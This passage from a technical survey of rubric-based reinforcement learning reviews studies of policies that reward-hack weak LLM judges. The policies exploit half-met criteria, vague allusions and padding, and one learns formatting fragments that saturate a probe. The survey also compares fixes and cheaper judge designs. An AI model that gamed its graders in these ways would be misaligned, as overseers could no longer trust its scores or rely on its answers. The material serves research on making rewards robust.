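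*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) reaches a related result for employees. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and minds only the total amount of effort. The worker dislikes risk, and the employer pays a bonus that is linear in noisy measurements of the results. If the employer needs a task that nobody can measure, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from it, and the best contract may be a flat wage. This assumes that the worker will do some work without a bonus. In a policy, the base model's existing habits correspond to that unrewarded work, and weak optimisation, such as an early stop or a strong penalty for drifting from the base model, is the closest equivalent of a flat wage.

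### How a weak judge loses track of quality

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by a Scale AI team, has the most detailed measurements of both faults. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. They ran each domain twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak training verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept all other settings the same. Every 25 updates, a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per domain. The panel never supplied the training reward.

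The team wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. They looked at criteria that the training verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. Let N be 1 for such a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion and 0 otherwise. With w as the criterion's weight, and with sums over all prompts and criteria,

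exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 2, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

| Training verifier | Domain | Verdicts that wrongly credit | Verdicts that wrongly reject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39% rising to 65% |
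| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two middle columns describe the untrained policy's answers and use the panel's majority vote as the standard. A judge that wrongly credits one criterion in ten on those answers can therefore be wrong about most of the credit that training adds. The problem also occurred in larger policies. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak verifier again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

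Some of the rise may come from how the measure works, because once real improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are genuine, and the share of mistaken ones can grow even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. But the training reward did diverge from the other scores. Under the weak medical verifier, it kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250 and was 0.36 at update 450. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at 29.3% at update 200 and then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain over the base model's 21.4%. With the strong verifier, the policy reached 31.9% and stayed close to it. Training with the weak verifier still produced a better policy than no training, but the later updates either didn't improve it or made it worse.

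The team also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and compared how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. The measure works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can see. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could read the criteria, about twice the highest score reached by training with the weak verifier when the model couldn't read them.

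### The errors that judges make

The team collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs, had GPT-5.4 describe the logical error in each, and had a smaller model sort the descriptions into three types. The examples here adapt these types to the Curie rubric.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sample meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It names both Nobel Prizes but gives no years |
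| The judge infers something the sample never states | 34.6% | It calls her a pioneer of radioactivity, and the judge credits the discovery of radium |
| The judge accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | It says she helped the war effort, and the judge credits the X-ray units |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should reduce the most common kind, though it would also increase the number of verdicts.

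Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 samples that a training judge had marked as correct and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met one criterion, leaving generic remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic remarks, the two judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic remarks did. A model made the edits, so some traces of the content may have survived, but probably not in most cases.

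In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The sampled answer only states that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

A single mistaken verdict can change what GRPO reinforces. In the Curie example, sample C got the Nobel Prizes wrong, scored 0.7 and had an advantage of zero. If the judge wrongly credits that criterion, C scores 1.0 and its advantage becomes +0.67. The advantage of sample B, which got the prizes right, drops from +0.65 to +0.37, so the update favours C over B.

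Random verifier errors do less damage. Suppose a verifier randomly credits an unmet criterion with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a met one with probability ρ⁻. Meeting the criterion then raises the expected verdict by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Only this difference matters in GRPO, because GRPO compares samples with each other. With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, the difference is 70% of what it would be with a perfect verifier, but it still favors samples that meet the criterion.

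Gupta and Joshi find that the distinction between random and learnable errors explains most of the apparent conflicts in the literature. In one mathematics experiment they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

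Policies can learn to exploit most of rubric judges' errors, because they can easily produce vague allusions and half-met requirements. Whether a policy discovers a particular weakness depends partly on chance. When researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, and never exploited the other two. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore only a rough guide to how reliable it will be in training. This evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical.

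### A better judge that still rewards worse answers

The Scale AI team isolated omission by changing how the panel judged. They took the final medical policy from the run with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. When the three judges applied the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

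| Dimension | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is close to what the limited-resources model predicts. The quality the rubric rewards improves, and the others decline. The scarcest resource seems to be the reader's attention, since every sentence the policy adds to satisfy a criterion makes the answer longer. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

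Mistaken verdicts, however, did more harm than missing criteria. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak verifier, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Switching to the strong verifier therefore removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. The remaining decline is an upper estimate of the harm from missing criteria, because the strong verifier still makes errors. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the judges without a rubric preferred the base model in only 57% of cases, excluding ties.

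A more serious doubt is that the result may depend on the judging prompt. The judges had no rubric, but their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A different prompt might have produced a different winner. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, reused these instructions and then repeated some of their comparisons with another judging prompt. One of their trained policies beat the base model 20.7% of the time under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. They did not repeat the test for policies trained on the standard rubric reward, so nobody has shown that the 78.4% preference would hold under a different prompt.

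The panel is also an imperfect standard. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure, against about 3,200 expert labels per domain. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training verifier, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it was about as accurate as the panel used to check it. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore be disagreements between equally accurate judges. Errors that the panel and the verifier share could bias the results the other way, because the panel would not catch them. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which the policy learned outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference. The Scale AI team ran each configuration only once, so their error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

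### Why rubrics list merits more readily than faults

The proposed cause of the omission result is that rubrics put much more weight on including content than on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The team used a language model to classify the criteria in the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and 1.1% fitted neither group. Nearly half of the total weight went to specific statements that an answer should make.

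Training accordingly raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5% and slightly lowered the share of fault criteria it met, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, the easiest thing to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, while specific statements rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Faults are harder to list than required content because they depend on what the policy writes. The prompt largely determines which facts a good biography of Curie should contain, so a writer can list them before seeing any sample, but nobody can list every false date, invented quotation and digression that a sample might contain. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers all the falsehoods, but the judge then has to check every claim in the answer to give one verdict. That verdict is the same for one error as for ten, so errors after the first don't lower the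 reward further.

The policy seems to have made more errors because it made more claims, while its error rate stayed steady. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not change (−0.01). As the team acknowledges, these correlations can't establish that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the longer answers. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on faults, but the team did not train a policy on them for comparison.

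### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Putting more weight on faults would fix the problem if the imbalance in weights were its only cause. Ryu and colleagues tried this with the same 7-billion-parameter policy and medical prompts. They also tried adding two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. In the table, coverage is the weighted share of criteria met, and precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

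| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | n/a |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Extra weight on faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Preference over the base model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

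Neither repair to the rubric made much difference. A language model chose the new weights, so the increase may have been too small. The two general criteria explicitly covered the missing qualities but still had little effect, probably because samples tie on them. Every sample with some padding fails the criterion against padding, and GRPO ignores ties.

FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues propose, measures precision sentence by sentence and so gives partial credit. The calculation has four steps:

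1. A language model divides the answer into n units of about one sentence each.
2. It matches each criterion to the units that address it. Every criterion has one point of credit to share equally among its matching units, so four sentences that repeat the same advice get a quarter of a point each.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer.
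4. The judge separately decides whether each unit is factually correct.

Precision P is the number of units that are both necessary and correct, divided by n. Coverage C is the usual rubric reward. FORK combines them in a weighted harmonic mean:

R = (1 + β²) × P × C / (β² × P + C)

Coverage and precision count equally when β = 1, and a larger β favours coverage. With β = 1, an answer with a coverage of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.62. If padding raises coverage to 0.85 but lowers precision to 0.3, the reward drops to 0.44, whereas the standard reward would rise.

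The results in the table use β = 1. With β = 1.25, coverage matched the standard reward's at 35.8%, and precision was still 49.0%. FORK raised the win rate against the base model from 7.1% with the standard reward to 74.1% on HealthBench, and from 38.6% to 61.5% in science. The higher medical baselines in the paper's abstract, 10.6% and 22.1%, are for a method that adds criteria during training. The difference is also visible in individual answers. When asked about a cough, the policy trained with the standard reward wrote a full reply, signed it "Stay well! Qwen", and then began again several times until it ran out of space.

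Two comparisons make FORK look less remarkable. A policy trained directly on a judge's preference over the base model, with no explicit precision score, won almost as often as one trained with FORK, but lost five points of coverage. On the 1-to-7 scales, FORK did not make the policy more accurate than the base model (4.81 against 4.90) or more concise (4.49 against 5.58), so it mostly prevents the damage that the standard reward does. Its overall lead over the base model, 5.20 against 4.94, came from completeness and safety.

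FORK uses the rubric to determine which parts of an answer are necessary. If a sentence warns of a dangerous drug interaction and no criterion mentions it, the sentence earns no credit and lowers precision, whereas the standard reward would ignore it. The method therefore suits rubrics that already include most of what belongs in an answer, and it could do harm where the gaps are large. Judged against the rubric itself, the credit system works fairly well. When Ryu and colleagues deleted the units it marked as unnecessary from 40 base-model answers, coverage barely fell until 40% of all units were gone. Coverage fell steadily from the start when a judge had picked the unnecessary units directly.

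### Asking the judge for evidence

Fan and Yoon start from verifier error instead. In their method, MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is the ordinary verdict. Coverage, in a narrower sense than in FORK, is whether the answer contains the required information or action at all. Support is whether the answer and the permitted sources back it up. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three:

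credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the stent example, a judge might give the remark about regional guidelines 0.9 for satisfaction. But the answer doesn't include a question about where the patient lives, so coverage and credit should both be near 0. The same judge produces all three scores, so the gain depends on the judge being less easily misled when it answers a more specific question.

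Two further terms deal with faults that no criterion lists. The first caps the weighted average of the credits at U, a score for how well the evidence supports the whole answer. The second multiplies the result by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with an average credit of 0.9, U = 0.6 and Q = 0.5 gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. For most tasks, Fan and Yoon add a reward that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A small model reads only the policy's answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. MetaRubric also revises the rubric's wording and weights between training stages.

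MetaRubric's headline result is a gain of 6 to 20 points over GRPO on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts. Most of that gain disappears against a stronger baseline. Gemma-e2b scored 51.6% with GRPO, 72.0% with MetaRubric and 70.8% with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how advantages and answer lengths are normalised but doesn't change the judging. Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard was slightly higher with Dr. GRPO (13.3) than with MetaRubric (13.0).

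The evidence checks account for only part of the improvement. When Fan and Yoon removed only these checks, Qwen3-4B scored 1.2 points lower on HealthBench-Hard, and a related model scored 2.6 points lower on a benchmark of dental X-rays. With one training run per setting, differences of this size could be noise. The deletion test's evidence that judges credit absent content is stronger than the evidence from these scores that MetaRubric fixes the problem. MetaRubric also adds computation, because the judge has to produce three scores for every criterion instead of one.

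## Making each check cheaper

A language model that judges a criterion has to read the answer and then write a verdict, usually after some reasoning. A developer who still wants to check every criterion can try to reduce the reading or the writing, or hand the work to code or a smaller model. These methods have made verdicts tens or even hundreds of times cheaper, but the cost of a whole training run can fall by much less.

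### Whole-rubric grading in practice

The formula given earlier implies that grading 26 criteria in one call processes about a tenth of the tokens that 26 separate calls need. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured the saving in money and found it much smaller. They had three inexpensive commercial judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) give 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 essays, dialogues and other answers with human labels. They ran each judge twice, once with a request per criterion and once with a request per answer. Sending a request per criterion took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek.

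Grading the whole rubric in one call saved less than the estimated tenfold, mainly because these judges reason before they answer. The estimate assumed that a criterion and its verdict take 70 tokens together, but in separate calls the judges wrote between about 170 and 850 tokens per verdict, which made up more than half of each judge's bill. Sending the answer once cut the input to about a third, but the output fell by only 29 to 34% because the judges still reasoned about every criterion. Whole-rubric grading saves more when there are more criteria. Gemini's separate calls cost 1.33 times as much as whole-rubric grading on HealthBench conversations with two criteria each, and 2.47 times as much on dialogues with ten.

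Accuracy hardly fell. Three judges and nine sets of labels gave 27 comparisons between the two methods. The methods were within five points of each other in 16 comparisons, and 7 were inconclusive. The other four were two gains of about six points, both on learner essays, and two losses of about five. All six comparisons on the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, which are the most similar to training rubrics, fell within five points. Individual verdicts were less stable than the averages. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the criteria when it saw the whole rubric, although repeating a sample of the whole-rubric requests also changed 13.8% of the verdicts.

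By contrast, *RubricEval* (2026), which tested judges on 3,486 verdicts about instruction following, found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate than judging the whole checklist at once. Explicit reasoning also improved accuracy, and GPT-4o got only 55.97% of a hard subset right. The two results may be compatible, because judges that reason by default can work through a list item by item. But no answer in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had more than about ten criteria, so it provides little evidence about rubrics with 26.

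One reason to expect trouble is the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an answer colours its verdicts on separate points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve LLM judges on student essays. After accounting for the essays themselves, the correlation between trait scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how it is calculated. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another, and under the second, no LLM judge showed a larger effect than the more halo-prone human.

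A judge can check the whole rubric in a single call and still return a separate verdict for each criterion. The code can then apply the weights, which avoids the loss of information that *Rubric Curriculum RL* derives for one overall verdict.

### Sharing the prompt and overlapping the work

Separate calls cost less if they share most of their input. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes a prompt that starts with the judge's instructions, the output format and the conversation, and ends with the criterion. Only the criterion changes between calls for the same answer, so prefix caching can reuse the rest. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, reading a 1,000-token answer 26 times costs as much as 3,500 uncached tokens instead of 26,000.

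The order of the criterion and the answer affects the cost, as Rao and Callison-Burch's bills show. Their separate requests put the criterion before the answer. Luna's provider served about 80% of the input from its cache, but nearly all of that was the fixed instructions at the start. The provider charged full price for the text of the answer in all but three requests. The cost ratio of 1.82 between separate and joint grading might therefore have been lower with the criterion at the end.

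Baichuan-M3's training system also starts judging each answer as soon as the policy finishes it. Meanwhile, other parts compute the probabilities needed for the update, such as the answer's probability under the fixed reference model. The judge does the same amount of work, but it delays training less. The report describes the time saved by sharing prompts as substantial but gives no figure.

It does give figures for a different kind of reuse. Besides applying the rubric, the system checks the medical claims in each answer by searching authoritative sources. The system stores each result and reuses it when the same claim, or one with a very similar meaning, comes up again. This works because a claim's truth doesn't depend on which sample contains it, and samples of the same prompt repeat many claims in different words. The share of claims already in the store rose from below 40% to around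 80%, and the number of searches fell by about 85%. Matching by meaning adds errors, because two claims that differ only in the dose of a drug can look equivalent.

### Sending mechanical criteria to code

A program can compare dates, numbers or coordinates more reliably than a judge can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses this in training a 30-billion-parameter policy that answers questions about images. About 61% of the criteria in the data for its judge go to deterministic code. The check has two steps:

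1. A language model reads the answer and extracts the value that the criterion concerns, such as a time or the position of an object. It doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.
2. A program compares the extracted value with the correct one.

The language model judges the remaining criteria directly and returns its verdicts in the same structured reply as its extracted values. The code doesn't reduce the number of calls, because the model still has to read every answer. A script that works on the raw text, such as a word counter, does avoid the call, but few facts in a prose answer have such a fixed form. Nearly half of the weight in the medical and science rubrics discussed earlier went to specific statements, which a person or model has to find in the text first.

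In tests, the code made the reward harder to fool. The team built 1,000 defective answers, including some that reason at length but never state a final answer and some that deliberately attack the judge. With the code, the judge gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of the answers without a conclusion and 18.0% of the attacks, compared with 15.1% and 21.2% without it. On ordinary answers the code made no useful difference, with 95.0% accuracy against 95.3%. Hiding the correct value from the extractor mattered about as much, since showing it raised the rate on attacks to 22.4%. These differences are modest, but training repeatedly rewards any error that the policy learns to exploit.

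### Distilling a large judge into a smaller one

Before training, the judge model in that system handled only 71.7% of criteria correctly, and its errors often came from choosing the wrong kind of check. Training it to imitate the combined verdicts of several frontier models raised the figure to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning on the same verdicts raised it to 95.0%. The first step is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

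In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used distillation to make a judge fast enough for training. They started with 2,000 examples from OpenRubrics, a public collection of prompts, each with a rubric and two answers, one labelled as better. Qwen3-32B graded both answers on each criterion. The team kept only the gradings that agreed with the labelled preference and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The smaller judge returns all its verdicts in one pass. Distillation raised its accuracy on 1,500 pairs of answers from 86.3% to 93.2%.

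A judge with a quarter of the parameters needs roughly a quarter of the compute per token, and the teacher's work is done only once. The accuracy figure measures agreement with OpenRubrics labels, which record which answer is better but not which criteria each answer meets. It is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with people who checked each criterion.

### Judges that write no text

Even a small judge model spends much of its running time generating text. Some newer judges generate no text and return only a probability for each permitted verdict.

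Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, describe a judge for rubrics with several levels per criterion, such as a scale from 1 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter language model converts the answer and its criterion into one vector, and the description of each level into another. Small trained networks then map these vectors into a shared space, where x stands for the answer and ℓₖ for level k:

probability of level k = exp(100 × cos(x, ℓₖ)) / sum of the same expression over all levels

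The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the level whose description best matches the answer gets the highest probability. The level vectors don't depend on the answer, so the judge can compute them once and store them. A verdict then takes about 28 milliseconds, whether each description has 10 tokens or 3,000. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge takes 32 milliseconds with 10-token descriptions and 516 with 3,000-token ones.

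That 18-fold difference would be much smaller for most training rubrics, because a yes-or-no criterion, such as one about Curie's Nobel Prizes, needs only a short description, and the two judges are almost equally fast with short descriptions. The comparison was also run without prompt caching, which could remove much of an ordinary judge's repeated reading. On new criteria from the same sources as its training data, RubriX was right 75.4% of the time, against 49.8% for the Qwen judge. It was less accurate on other benchmarks with human labels. Jev, a commercial model, was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets, by 4.8 points on HealthBench and 14.1 on a checklist for legal answers.

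Jev is what its makers call a decision model, the main subject of Rao and Callison-Burch's study. A decision model takes an answer and all its criteria in one request and returns probabilities without explanations. About 5,000 verdicts from Jev cost 6.3 cents. The three language-model judges, which checked one criterion at a time, cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much. At Jev's average price, the 26 million verdicts of the hypothetical medical run would cost around $330, compared with at least $17,000 at the GPT-4o rate. Longer answers would raise Jev's price, but with a roughly fiftyfold difference, it could rise several times over and still be much lower.

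Jev and the Decider, an open-weight decision model from Perplexity, were about as accurate as judges that check one criterion at a time. In the 27 comparisons with those judges, Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four, while the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. On HealthBench, Jev agreed with physicians on 77.1% of criteria and the Decider on 75.4%, while the language-model judges ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%.

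Both studies tested their judges on fixed sets of answers. Neither used its judges to train a policy, so it remains unknown how reliable these judges are when a policy is learning to score well on them.

### Reading a verdict from a hidden state

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues, tests a judge of this kind in training. Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a vector called a hidden state. The last token's hidden state can contain information about all the text before it. If that text includes an answer, a criterion and the question of whether the answer meets it, the model may represent the correct verdict internally even if it would write the wrong one.

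The team extracted the verdict with a linear probe, a very simple classifier, as follows:

1. They gave a frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, a prompt containing the question, the answer and one criterion.
2. They took the hidden state h of the last token at one layer and rescaled each number in it by its mean and standard deviation over the training examples.
3. The probe multiplied each number in h by a learned weight and added the results and a constant b. It converted the total into a probability:

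p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights a and the constant b, but not the language model's own parameters, so that p is high when GPT-4o labels the criterion as met and low when it labels it as unmet. Using different layers within the second half of the network made little difference. The reward is the usual weighted average, with probabilities instead of 0-or-1 verdicts. If a criterion of weight 3 has p = 0.9 and one of weight 1 has p = 0.4, the reward is (2.7 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.775.

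On 4,518 held-out verdicts about science answers, the probe's agreement with GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.835. The same model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts, and 0.449 when the team compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word. In most of its written errors, the model marked a criterion as met when it wasn't. For example, one answer about stars said that hydrogen fuses into helium but didn't explain how mass becomes energy. The written verdict gave credit for that explanation, and the probe correctly rejected it.

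This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the judge was not. When the team fine-tuned the same 1.7-billion-parameter model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its score rose to 0.708. On a second benchmark, with six standardised criteria per prompt, the fine-tuned judge even beat the probe on weighted accuracy, by 0.902 to 0.875. Small models contain useful information about whether an answer meets a criterion, but a probe isn't always the best way to extract it.

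A probe is also less accurate on data unlike its training data. Adding answers from two other model families lowered its agreement with GPT-4o to 0.741. In a separate test, a probe trained on science scored 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

### The probe as a reward

For training, the team fitted new probes on 500 science answers that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each judge in turn, using GRPO on 1,600 prompts with four samples each, and compared the policies after 800 updates. GPT-4o graded the final policies on 100 held-out prompts.

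| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | n/a | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B judge that writes verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

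The agreement column comes from the earlier benchmark, for which the probes had more training data. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe has the highest score, but its interval overlaps the 8-billion-parameter generative judge's, and each result comes from one training run. The four probes average 0.575, slightly less than the generative judge's 0.594. GPT-4o produced both the probes' training labels and the final grades, which favours judges that imitate it. The safe conclusion is that a small probe can train a policy about as well as a much larger judge.

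The improvement over the base policy is better supported. In a blind comparison, a member of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 of 100 prompts and the base policy on 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't use rubrics, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

### Ten times the judging for a quarter more time

The probe needed 2.33 hours of judging up to the comparison point, and the generative judge needed 24.98 hours, or 10.7 times as much. The whole training run took 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe and 11 hours 12 minutes with the generative judge, only 1.26 times as long.

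The two ratios differ because the judging total adds up calls that ran at the same time, which is how the generative judge's 25 hours fitted inside an 11-hour run. The run also included sampling and policy updates, which were needed whichever judge supplied the reward.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much judging slowed training. Suppose it held up the generative run for a share f of the total time, the probe divided this delay by 10.7, and everything else took equally long. Then

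time saved = f × (1 − 1/10.7)

The saving was 2 hours 20 minutes out of 11 hours 12 minutes, or 21%, so f is about 0.23. Even a judge that took no time would have shortened the run by less than a quarter. In this set-up, speeding up sampling could have saved more time than speeding up the judge further.

That conclusion depends on the generative judge running many calls at once. If the calls ran one at a time, judging would add 25 hours to roughly 8.6 hours of other work and take up three quarters of the total. A provider's rate limit can force some calls to wait. The conclusion also doesn't apply to fees, because overlapping calls cost just as much for a developer who pays per call. Checking criteria that require a web search or a program run can also take far longer than the model needs to write an answer.

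Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on questions about scientific documents, with 2,048 samples per update. A 20-billion-parameter judge graded each sample in one call, with the source passage and the whole rubric in its prompt. They write that these calls "dominate wall-clock time", although 32 workers ran them in parallel. Xie and colleagues used only 32 samples per update, but more samples also mean more text for the policy to generate, so the number of samples alone doesn't explain the difference. The ratio between the judge's workload and the hardware available for it probably matters more. A claim that judging uses the most resources should therefore specify which resource and what hardware.

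### Why more accurate probes trained worse policies

Larger probes agreed more closely with GPT-4o on fixed answers, yet the policies trained with the 4B and 8B probes scored lower than the one trained with the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes' rewards saturated, meaning that almost every sample received nearly the maximum. They looked at eight groups of four samples from the end of each of three runs:

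| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B judge that writes verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers, and the 8B probe gave the answers in each group almost the same score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it stretches differences of a few ten-thousandths to the size of real differences in quality, and the update follows noise. If the minimum in the denominator is large enough to suppress those differences, the update does nothing. Testing a probe on a fixed set of good and bad answers doesn't reveal this weakness, because the probe can separate them well and still give the same score to all the similar answers that one policy writes.

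Saturation may also be a symptom of the policy exploiting the probe. By the end of training, the 8B probe rated its policy's answers at nearly 1.000 on average, while GPT-4o scored that policy at 0.506. One answer contained repeated fragments of chat formatting and scored zero with GPT-4o. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy the probe without satisfying the criteria, as can also happen with weak judges. Measurements from the end of the run can't show whether the rewards flattened before or after the policy found this weakness.

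The explanation is an extrapolation for the 4B probe, which the published measurements don't include. The intervals for the 4B and 1.7B probes' policies also overlap widely, so the difference between them may be chance. The 8B result is harder to dismiss. A developer choosing a cheap judge should at least check how much its rewards vary on the current policy's samples, as well as its accuracy on stored answers.

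### The limits of a cheaper verdict

All these methods reduce the time or money needed for each verdict, but the total still grows with the number of criteria. Xie and colleagues' probe takes about 0.08 seconds per criterion, or about 2 seconds for an answer with 26 criteria. RubriX also needs a separate pass for each criterion. A decision model handles all the criteria in one request, but each one it reads adds to the charge.

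Judges trained on another model's labels also learn that model's mistakes. When Xie and colleagues had a human annotator check GPT-4o's labels, the annotator agreed with 90.9% of the verdicts by weight, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. A probe that reproduces GPT-4o's verdicts perfectly would reproduce those errors, and an evaluation by GPT-4o would not reveal them.

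Judges with different designs also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident mistakes on criteria with graded levels and found that the language-model judges had given the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated the mistakes almost as often. Some of these cases may not be plain errors, because the human raters often disagreed about them. But the overlap limits how much a second judge can help when the first has low confidence. Sending Jev's low-confidence verdicts to one of the inexpensive language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable threshold.

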